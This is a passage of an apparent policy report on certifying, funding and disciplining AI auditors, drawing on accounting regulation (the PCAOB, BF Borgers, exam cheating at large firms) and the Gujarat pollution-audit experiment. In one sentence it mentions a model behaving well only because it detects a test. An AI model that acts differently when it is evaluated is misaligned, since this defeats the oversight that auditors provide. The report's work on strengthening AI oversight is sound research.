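Outside auditors sell their services to other companies, so the exemption would not cover them. They also have a source of demand that licensed software engineers lacked, because the audit law Illinois passed in July gives developers a reason to hire them. But auditors would have a reason to get certified only if another rule limited who may sign the audit. If developers can hire anyone, an AI certificate could attract as few people as the software exam did.

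The ACM's doubt about what to test still applies, and the California Chamber of Commerce has similarly objected that AI auditing lacks standards. A certification body could follow Parnas and set a practical task, such as finding a flaw examiners have hidden in a model. But marking it would require judgement, and Knight and Leveson warned that voluntary certificates were open to the same legal challenges as licensing exams. The body would also have to revise its tasks far more often than every three years.

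The fundamentals exam is easier to avoid. It was an obstacle for software engineers because they had to join an existing licensing system, but a new body certifying AI safety professionals can set its own entry requirements.

False assurance may be a bigger danger in AI than it was in software. Knight and Leveson argued that when a field is short of workers, an exam that shuts many of them out is unacceptable, so the pass mark stays low. AI auditing is short of workers now, and clients might trust anyone who passed an easy exam to test the most dangerous models. Most American engineering licences add to the risk of false assurance because they don't name the holder's speciality, so each engineer must judge what she is competent to do. An AI certificate could name the kinds of audit its holder has shown she can perform, and a panel could then discipline her for taking on other kinds.

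## How American accounting disciplines its auditors

An American accountant who audits public companies (those whose shares anyone can buy) answers to four bodies. Her state licenses her, a professional institute admits her as a member, and two national regulators decide whether she may work on public companies' accounts. Her job resembles an AI auditor's more than an engineer's job does, because she gives an opinion on someone else's work to people who cannot check it themselves.

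### Four bodies and what each can take away

State boards of accountancy license certified public accountants (CPAs), who must pass a national exam and meet state education and experience requirements. Only licensed accountants may perform audits, so an accountant who loses her licence can no longer sign an audit opinion. Colorado's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the board discipline an accountant for lying to obtain the certificate, for fraud or negligence in practice in any state, and for fraud or negligence over her own tax returns. Ordinary negligence is much easier to prove than the gross negligence at issue in the Hyatt case.

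The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is a voluntary body. It can expel a member, but she may keep auditing as long as she has her state licence.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares, decides who may "practise before" it, which includes auditing any accounts that a public company files. Under Rule 102(e), it can suspend or bar an accountant for deliberate or reckless violations of professional standards. It can also act on one "highly unreasonable" mistake if the accountant should have known the matter needed special care, or on repeated unreasonable mistakes that suggest she is incompetent. A well-meaning auditor who keeps making errors could therefore lose the right to practise before the SEC, though she might have passed Missouri's test of conscious indifference.

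The fourth body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress established to oversee audits of public companies (PCAOB, 2025). It registers firms and does not license individuals, but it can bar a person from working for any registered firm (the legal term is "associating" with one).

| Body | What it can take away | What the accountant may still do |
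|---|---|---|
| State board | Her licence | Bookkeeping and other unreserved work |
| AICPA | Her membership | Any audit her licence allows |
| SEC | Her right to practise before it | Audits of private companies |
| PCAOB | Her firm's registration, or her own right to work for a registered firm | Audits of private companies at an unregistered firm |

If a state revokes an accountant's licence, the SEC's rules automatically suspend her from practising before the SEC as well. An accountant barred by the SEC keeps her licence unless the state brings its own case and revokes it.

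### Arthur Andersen and the cost of punishing a whole firm

Arthur Andersen was one of the five firms that audited most large American companies, and it had about 28,000 employees in the United States. It audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. In October 2001, as the SEC began to ask about Enron, Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of documents. They stopped only in November, after the SEC subpoenaed the firm.

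Federal prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, as a firm, with obstructing justice. Many clients left before the trial, partly because a convicted firm could not practise before the SEC. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if the firm had sincerely believed its conduct was lawful, but the justices held that the offence required some awareness of wrongdoing. They did not find Andersen innocent. The firm won its appeal but did not regain its clients or its staff, most of whom had never worked on Enron. The SEC took until 2008 to bar the partner who had led the Enron audit.

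Most of Andersen's large clients moved to the four remaining big firms, which made it harder to close another one. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four, admitted to helping wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors agreed to hold off on a criminal case if the firm paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Fear of another collapse like Andersen's probably influenced the prosecutors.

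A regulator of AI auditors would face this problem from the start, because so few outside assessors are available. It would need penalties less severe than closing a firm, such as a ban on new clients or an outside monitor, and it would need the power to quickly remove the people responsible.

### How the PCAOB inspects and punishes

Accounting firms used to check each other's work through peer review. Congress replaced this for public company audits in July 2002, weeks after Andersen's conviction, by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the PCAOB and made it unlawful for an unregistered firm to audit a public company. The PCAOB inspects auditors of public companies every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise.

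Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky and read only part of each one, concentrating on difficult areas and problems the firm has had before. They also pick some areas unpredictably, as the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) explains. They work from the auditor's own records and the client's public filings, without direct access to the client's managers or books. A serious deficiency therefore means the auditor did not have enough evidence for her opinion, but the accounts may still be correct.

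The same method could work for AI audits, but only if auditors had to keep detailed records and developers let inspectors see the confidential parts.

An inspection report has a public part on individual audits and a confidential part on the firm's quality control, the procedures it uses to supervise staff and catch mistakes. If the firm fixes the quality control problems within 12 months, the PCAOB may never publish them. This gives the firm a strong reason to improve, but a company choosing an auditor during those 12 months cannot see the criticism.

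The PCAOB can investigate auditors and demand documents and testimony. It can suspend or bar someone who refuses to cooperate. For an isolated act of negligence, it can censure an auditor, require more training or impose a modest fine. Sarbanes-Oxley reserves suspension, revocation, bars and the largest fines for intentional or reckless conduct and for repeated negligence.

An auditor can appeal a PCAOB penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. The penalty normally doesn't take effect while the SEC reviews the case, and the PCAOB's hearings are private unless the board and the parties agree to open them. These rules protect the reputation of an auditor who did nothing wrong, but they also let one who committed violations keep signing audits, sometimes for years, for clients who don't know about the charges.

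### BF Borgers, an audit firm that faked its records

In 2019, PCAOB inspectors reviewed nine audits by BF Borgers, a firm in Lakewood, Colorado, and found serious deficiencies in eight. The firm had 80 public clients at the time. When the inspectors returned in 2021, it had 168, and all ten audits they reviewed were deficient. In one, the firm had done little to test the client's revenue except compare it with the previous year's figure and the client's own information system. In another, it did many of its checks after issuing its report.

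According to *Trump Media's accounting firm has a 100% deficiency rate* (Beyoud, White and Iacone, 2024), the firm had not hired more staff to handle the extra clients, and one person was responsible for 147 audits. In 2022, the PCAOB banned one of its audit directors for two years over failures in three audits. The firm kept operating, and by 2023 it had the eighth-highest number of public clients of any American auditor. In December 2023, Canada's audit regulator barred it from taking new clients there until it made improvements. Its best-known client, Donald Trump's Trump Media, kept it on when the company went public in March 2024 and dismissed criticism of the firm as partisan.

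On 3 May 2024, the SEC (2024) charged BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud. It found that staff had copied the records of earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The records included planning meetings that had never taken place and approvals that Borgers and a second reviewer had never given. Every audit needed that second review before the firm could issue a report. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* quotes the SEC's charge that the firm skipped this review for at least 1,625 filings and disclosures.

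The SEC found that faulty work by the audit firm BF Borgers had gone into more than 1,500 SEC filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The firm had 369 clients in that period, and in at least 75 per cent of the filings that relied on its work, that work did not meet PCAOB standards. Without admitting or denying the findings, BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspension from practising before the SEC.

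The suspension took effect immediately, and hundreds of small companies had to look for a new auditor at the same time, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024). The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) said annual reports filed from then on could not include any audit by BF Borgers. Since an annual report usually covers more than one year, many clients had to pay for a second audit of a year BF Borgers had already audited. Companies did not necessarily have to amend their old filings, and those that could not meet a deadline could ask for a short extension. A body that revokes an AI auditor's standing would need similar rules on which of her past reports still count.

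Borgers kept his Colorado licence for about five months after the SEC banned him, then surrendered it, according to *Benjamin F. Borgers surrenders Colorado CPA license* (Oliver). The state board had fined him $5,000 that March over flawed audits of retirement plans, as *BF Borgers Fined in Ontario For Unlicensed Auditing* (Bramwell, 2024) reported. It did not vote until August to refer him to the state's attorney general for revocation. By then he and his firm had also pleaded guilty in Ontario to practising there without a licence, and a court had ordered them to pay $65,000 in fines and costs. A prospective client who checked only Colorado's records that summer could have found him listed as a licensed accountant.

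The PCAOB had evidence of bad work almost five years before the SEC shut the firm out. But a high deficiency rate did not prove fraud. Beyoud and colleagues give an industry rate of 40 per cent for 2022, and BDO, a much better-known firm, had a rate of 66 per cent. The workload was a clearer warning. Nobody can properly supervise 147 audits of public companies in a year, and a regulator could have discovered that number without reading any audit files. A certification body for AI auditors could require each auditor to report how many audits they sign and how many hours they spend on each.

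### Cheating on the exams

Certification assumes that the people who passed the exams did so honestly. At several of the largest accounting firms, many did not.

The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for two kinds of cheating (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). Staff had obtained stolen information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and altered their records of those audits. Many had also shared answers to internal training exams. Some found they could lower the pass mark by tampering with the exam server, and a few passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct.

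Three partners later faced individual charges. According to the SEC (2020), they had shared exam answers and committed further misconduct while the firm was being investigated. The PCAOB (2022) also censured KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, for failing to supervise the people who used the stolen inspection data. It fined him $100,000, which was 1/500 of KPMG's fine but the largest it had imposed on an individual in a settled case at the time.

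Almost 50 auditors at Ernst & Young (EY) shared answers to the ethics part of the CPA licensing exam between 2017 and 2021, and hundreds more cheated on courses they needed to keep their licences, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters*. When the SEC asked about cheating, EY gave the impression that it had no current problem, although someone had already reported possible cheating on an ethics exam. EY did not correct its answer even after its senior lawyers discussed the matter with management. It admitted the facts and paid $100 million, the largest penalty the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022). It also had to hire two outside consultants, one to review its ethics policies and the other to examine how it had misled the SEC.

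KPMG's Dutch firm similarly misled regulators. Compliance Week's *KPMG Netherlands fined record $25M by PCAOB for exam cheating* reports that staff shared answers for five years and that the firm repeatedly misrepresented what it knew. The PCAOB permanently barred the firm's former head of assurance, a heavier penalty than Marcello's.

Fines this large suggest that regulators blamed the firms' management for the cheating as well as individuals. That seems right when hundreds of people take part. But fining a firm does not show which of its auditors know the material, so a certification body that discovered widespread cheating should cancel the affected results and make everyone retake the exam, including people it has no proof against.

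AI has made cheating easier. A partner at KPMG Australia uploaded the materials for a training course on AI into an AI tool and used it to help answer the test questions. The firm fined the partner A$10,000 and ordered a retake, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). The partner was a registered company auditor, and the firm had found 28 cases of AI-related cheating that financial year, according to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. In 2021, the PCAOB had fined the firm $450,000 over cheating on internal tests, according to Ho, in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*.

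Australia's corporate regulator confirmed the incident with KPMG but said it would not act until the partner's professional body began disciplinary proceedings. Audit firms had no duty to report such misconduct to the regulator, and partners were supposed to report themselves to their professional bodies. Barbara Pocock, a senator who had raised the case at an inquiry, called the system "toothless".

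Australian professional bodies can impose serious penalties once a case reaches them. In August 2026, a tribunal of Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand cancelled the practising certificates of two former KPMG partners in a separate matter and banned them from running a practice for a set period (Santhebennur, 2026, *Former KPMG partners given period practising ban*). The weak point in the AI case was reporting. A certification body could require employers to report exam cheating and treat a firm's failure to do so as an offence.

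The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, gave up remote exams in late 2025 because it could not keep up with the cheating. An AI certificate based on an online multiple-choice test would be especially easy to cheat on, since many candidates would be experts in the AI tools used to cheat. Supervised practical work, followed by questions about why the candidate chose each test, would be harder to cheat on but more expensive to mark.

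### Whether inspection improved audits

The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023, up from 40 per cent the year before. These rates cannot show whether inspection works, because inspectors look for risky audits and the PCAOB warns that results may not be comparable from year to year. Researchers have instead compared auditors who faced inspection with those who did not.

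*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could inspect and some of whom it could not because their countries refused access. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the difference. However, the countries that refused access may have differed in other ways, and the additional warnings were not necessarily correct.

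Investors also seem to have trusted company accounts more under the new regime. It reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, and *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used these differences to study its effect. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits once a company's audit came under the regime. This is good evidence that investors found the figures more believable, but investors can be wrong about an auditor, as Trump Media's may have been about BF Borgers.

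Inspection reports seem to have been less useful to companies choosing an auditor. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not treat the PCAOB's reports as a sign of an audit firm's quality. It concluded that the public knew less about audit firms under the PCAOB than under peer review, whose reports had disclosed quality control weaknesses. BF Borgers more than doubled its number of clients after failing its 2019 inspection, which fits the paper's finding.

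Critics say that the cost of registration and inspection drives small firms out of the market. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients left after Sarbanes-Oxley. These firms were generally worse than the ones that stayed, judging by their compliance, peer reviews and inspections. After changing auditors, their former clients were also more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. The paper concluded that inspection had improved audit quality by pushing weak auditors out.

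That is reassuring, but Sarbanes-Oxley also changed many other rules, so inspection may not explain every departure. Small AI evaluators may also differ from small audit firms, because some of the most capable testers work in small non-profits that could not easily pay for a large compliance department. An AI scheme could lose good evaluators unless it based fees on an evaluator's size and kept paperwork manageable.

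### Who pays for the PCAOB and who controls it

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory annual fee on public companies, brokers and dealers, with larger companies paying more. For 2026 the fee came to $306 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). Audit firms do not pay this fee, so the PCAOB does not have to please them to cover its costs. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which is a separate problem. Fines go to scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB has no financial reason to punish more people.

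However, the PCAOB depends heavily on the SEC, which appoints its board and must approve its standards and budget, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback* explains. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has also been able to dismiss board members without giving a reason. A change of government can therefore change how strictly the PCAOB treats auditors.

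In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate. The SEC then replaced the PCAOB's leaders and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million. The chair's pay fell by 52 per cent and other board members' by 42 per cent, after years of complaints that they earned far more than the heads of federal agencies, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The PCAOB expected to cut its staff from 864 to 817 during the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*.

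The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans in June to revamp inspections and focus them more on firms' quality control systems (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). That could catch a firm like BF Borgers sooner, because its impossible workload was a quality control problem. But the PCAOB has also proposed dropping some of the quality control rules it adopted in 2024, including one that required the largest firms to have an outside expert assess their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced plans to close the office that represented investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

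In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a plan for the years to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027. The SEC still has to approve the budget, which would be about 12 per cent smaller than in 2025. According to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026), the plan directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes "demonstrable financial damage". The draft plan was broader, and in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* a board member referred to significant violations that "pose risks" to investors, the integrity of audits and financial markets.

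The difference matters because a bad audit can go unnoticed for years if the client is honest or lucky. Like Missouri's engineering board, the PCAOB may act before anyone has been hurt. If it waits for losses, it is less likely to stop another firm like BF Borgers early.

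## Conflicts of interest and the Gujarat pollution audit experiment

American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and most outside evaluators of AI depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. In 2009 and 2010, researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested having someone other than the factory choose and pay its pollution auditor. Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within its pollution limits, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

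### Why an honest auditor may still go easy on a client

A company that dislikes an audit report can hire a different auditor next time. An auditor who needs the work therefore has a reason to be lenient, and a dishonest one may sell a clean report.

An honest auditor feels the same pressure in smaller decisions, such as whether an odd result is a real fault or a glitch, and whether to spend another day on tests. If she gives the client the benefit of the doubt each time, no single decision looks wrong. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

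The way companies choose auditors makes this worse. Even if no auditor deliberately softened a report, some would naturally be more lenient than others, and companies would tend to hire the lenient ones.

### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors. The auditors had to visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

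The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Each four-person team needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. If the regulator found a report inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void their reports on other plants.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Duflo and her co-authors concluded that auditors often hadn't taken all the measurements.

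### How the experiment worked

The researchers studied 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fixed rate of 45,000 rupees covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these rechecks but not when they would happen.

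In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges rechecked a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

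The rechecks showed that audits under the old system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but 59 per cent of the recheck readings were over it. Many of the auditors' figures were suspiciously close to the limit.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: auditors falsely reported a reading within the limit | 29% | 5% |
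| Particulates: auditors reported 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: rechecks found 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the rechecks found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

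About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The difference was also partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

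The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report, made almost all the cuts in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time when it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the plant was just over the limit. More honest AI audits would probably also change what developers do only if a regulator or customer acts on the results.

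### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment is strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives changes what they report. It cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in that system got all the parts.

Some weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks both helped. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, and auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system if one of their plants had recently been rechecked. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since auditors whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Random assignment without rechecks would leave auditors free to take bribes.

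Auditors under both systems could lose their certification for false reports, so the experiment did not test revocation. Under the old system, that threat had not stopped them from reporting falsely, but hardly anyone checked their work, so they had little reason to expect revocation. Under the new system, they may have reported more honestly partly because they feared losing well-paid work if a recheck exposed them. A body that certifies AI auditors should therefore budget for rechecking their work, because the power to revoke certificates is of little use if nobody finds the bad audits.

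Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, the state's software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But by 2019 the regulator had not introduced on-site rechecks. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the reason. The reduced version may not work as well as the one the researchers tested.

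In August 2025, India introduced national rules for certifying and registering environmental auditors. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* notes that auditors can lose their standing for misconduct, but argues that India will also need pooled fees so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

### Conflicts that are particular to AI

Many of the people best able to audit an AI developer own shares in one, often because they used to work there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that former employees of a privately owned developer may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. An auditor may also own a small stake through an index fund without having chosen it, which is a much weaker conflict than holding shares worth more than her annual salary.

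Past or prospective employment at a developer can bias an auditor even if she owns no stake in it. She may have to judge safeguards that her former colleagues built, or she may hope the developer will hire her. The hope of a job is harder to regulate than past employment because it leaves no record until she applies.

Free computing credit could create a similar tie. Testing a large model takes many runs, and a small non-profit might struggle to pay for them. If the developer provides the credit, the evaluator has something to lose by offending the developer, even if it receives no cash.

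Evaluators also depend on developers for continued access to their models. A financial auditor who loses one client can look for another, but someone who evaluates the most advanced models has only a few developers to approach. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not remove this dependence unless the law also gave them a right of access.

The last conflict can arise even if the auditor has no ties to the developer. Auditors increasingly use AI for part of their work, and an auditor might use a model that the developer built. If the audited system has a blind spot, a closely related model may well have the same one.

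### Grading an auditor's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to measure this problem in audits of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. It grades independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the auditee, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence.

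| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that reveal later changes |
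| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components | Records from a protected system that also prevents the provider from inventing them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would get 0 overall if she used the auditee's own model to check the agent's own account of what it did. If a company won't disclose which technology it uses, the grade for shared technology can be at most 1.

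The reason for grading shared technology is statistical. Suppose the auditee's system and the auditor's model each miss a fault with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two checks each miss 10 per cent of faults, both miss only 1 per cent when their misses are unrelated, but 10 per cent when their misses are perfectly correlated, in which case the second check adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate a correlation of about 0.44 from an earlier study of nine AI judges built on seven families of models, which would mean that both miss 4.9 per cent. Using another vendor's model therefore helps, but less than one might expect. The estimate is rough because those judges were scoring text, not auditing.

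The paper also models whole audits. In its worst case, an outside firm that uses the auditee's family of models finds and reports 8.9 per cent of the faults the auditee missed. An internal team with unrelated technology and well-protected records finds and reports 51.6 per cent. These figures depend on assumed values, including that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90 per cent of the faults it finds. The Gujarat results give a reason to doubt that value. Under the old system there, auditors paid by the auditee reported only about a third as many violations as the rechecks found. Many of them may not have taken the measurements at all, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the paper probably underestimates how much it matters who pays the auditor.

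The overall grade can also be misleading. The internal team gets an overall grade of only 1, yet in the model it does better than an audit with a 2 in every column. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. A certification body could require this in every audit report, since readers would learn much more from the grades than from a statement that the auditor was "independent".

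### Safeguards and other ways to pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out safeguards for audits of the most advanced models. Several of its co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would have to follow these rules but could also gain business from wider auditing.

The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial and advisory ties, ideally in a public register. It also recommends separating auditing from consulting and imposing cooling-off periods on people who move between developers and audit firms. An audit firm should not depend too heavily on one client. Other professions often cap the fees from one client at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual total, but with so few leading AI developers, a specialist firm might be unable to stay below that limit.

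Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts that they negotiate individually, and the public sometimes doesn't know who they are. Standard terms would guarantee every auditor a minimum of access, independence and freedom to report.

Brundage and his co-authors say that payment should never depend on an audit's result, but they recognise that this is not enough, because an auditor may still want to be hired again. They list other sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They call for more research rather than choosing between them.

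A levy or a regulator's pool is closest to what worked in Gujarat, provided the developer does not choose the auditor. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they pay for covered losses, but less reason to care about harm that the policy excludes or that is too large for them to pay for. Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year and any of them could measure the same pollutants. A regulator could instead draw at random from the few evaluators with the right speciality. It might also keep them in place for several years, as Duflo and her co-authors suggest for audits where the auditor needs time to get to know the client.

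### Whether strict rules would leave too few auditors

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. If a certification body rejected everyone who owned shares in a developer or had recently worked for one, the remaining auditors might be independent but unable to recognise a serious problem.

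The paper's compromise is to apply the strictest rules to the lead auditor, who should own no direct stake in the company she audits. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. Any exception to the usual rules would need a public justification.

This seems sensible for past employment, where inside knowledge is valuable and the bias may fade with time, but less convincing for shares. A lead auditor may be unable to check a specialist's work on a difficult technical question, so a specialist who owns many shares in the audited company could in practice decide the result. A certification body could bar her from auditing that company but let her audit its competitors, although she might then profit from being too harsh on them.

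The Gujarat experiment also weakens the objection. The same audit firms reported more honestly once someone other than the audited plants chose them, paid them and checked their work, so a regulator can reduce bias without excluding anyone. More firms volunteered for the new system than it could use, probably because it paid well. Where AI auditors are too scarce for strict personal rules, it is better to start by changing who hires and pays them.

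## Voluntary certificates for AI auditors and the British plan for a profession

AI auditors can already choose from several private certificates. The British government wants to make their work a recognised profession. In June 2026 it launched a group to prepare for this, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. The group is starting with a voluntary code of ethics.

### Three certificates compared

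ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) in May 2025. Candidates must already hold either ISACA's own certificate for IT auditors or a qualification from an accounting or internal audit body on ISACA's list. Those who qualify the second way must also work in IT audit or IT advice.

PECB, a private certification body, offers a Lead Auditor certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. These systems are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI.

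IEEE's CertifAIEd certificate covers AI ethics and is aimed at a wider group, including lawyers, insurance underwriters, HR staff and legislators. Holders learn to assess AI systems for accountability, transparency, privacy and bias, and can then be certified as lead assessors.

| | Advanced in AI Audit | ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | CertifAIEd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An active audit or accounting qualification | Five years' work, including two in AI management; 300 hours of auditing; two references | One year's work using AI; a preparatory course |
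| Exam | 90 questions in 2.5 hours; pass mark 450 on a scale up to 800 | Three hours, multiple choice; pass mark 70% | An exam after the course |
| Renewal | 30 hours of training over three years, at least 10 each year; annual fee | 90 hours of audit work or training over three years; annual fee | Every three years |
| Main grounds for losing it | Missed training or fees, exam fraud, loss of the underlying qualification, breach of the ethics code | Missed hours or fees, false claims about the certificate, breach of the ethics code or any other rule | None given in the description of the certificate |

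The details of the AAIA exam come from Training Camp's *What is AAIA*, a guide by a company that sells training.

A candidate could meet PECB's entry requirements, which look the strictest, without ever having given an independent opinion on another company. PECB's *Certification Rules and Policies* count internal audits towards the 300 hours, along with gap analyses, in which an auditor tells a company where it falls short of a standard.

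The exam is mostly about audit procedure. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, five of its seven subjects cover the principles of auditing and how to prepare, conduct, close and manage audits. Candidates must distinguish machine learning from deep learning, but the syllabus has nothing on testing a model for dangerous behaviour. The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that someone can run an orderly audit of a company's AI procedures, but poor evidence that they would notice a model behaving well only because it had detected a test.

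ISACA lets most AAIA candidates take the exam remotely, despite the risk of cheating, but those in India, mainland China and Hong Kong must go to a test centre.

### The standards for certifiers and audit firms

PECB wrote its scheme to comply with ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The scheme bases its exam on an analysis of what a lead auditor does, and it sets rules for renewal, suspension, revocation and appeals. But ISO/IEC 17024 contains general requirements for certifiers and does not specify what an AI auditor needs to know, so a certifier could follow it and still run a fair exam on the wrong subjects.

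ISO/IEC 42006 applies to organisations that audit companies' AI management systems and certify that the systems meet ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces many of ISO/IEC 42006's requirements in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist for applicants.

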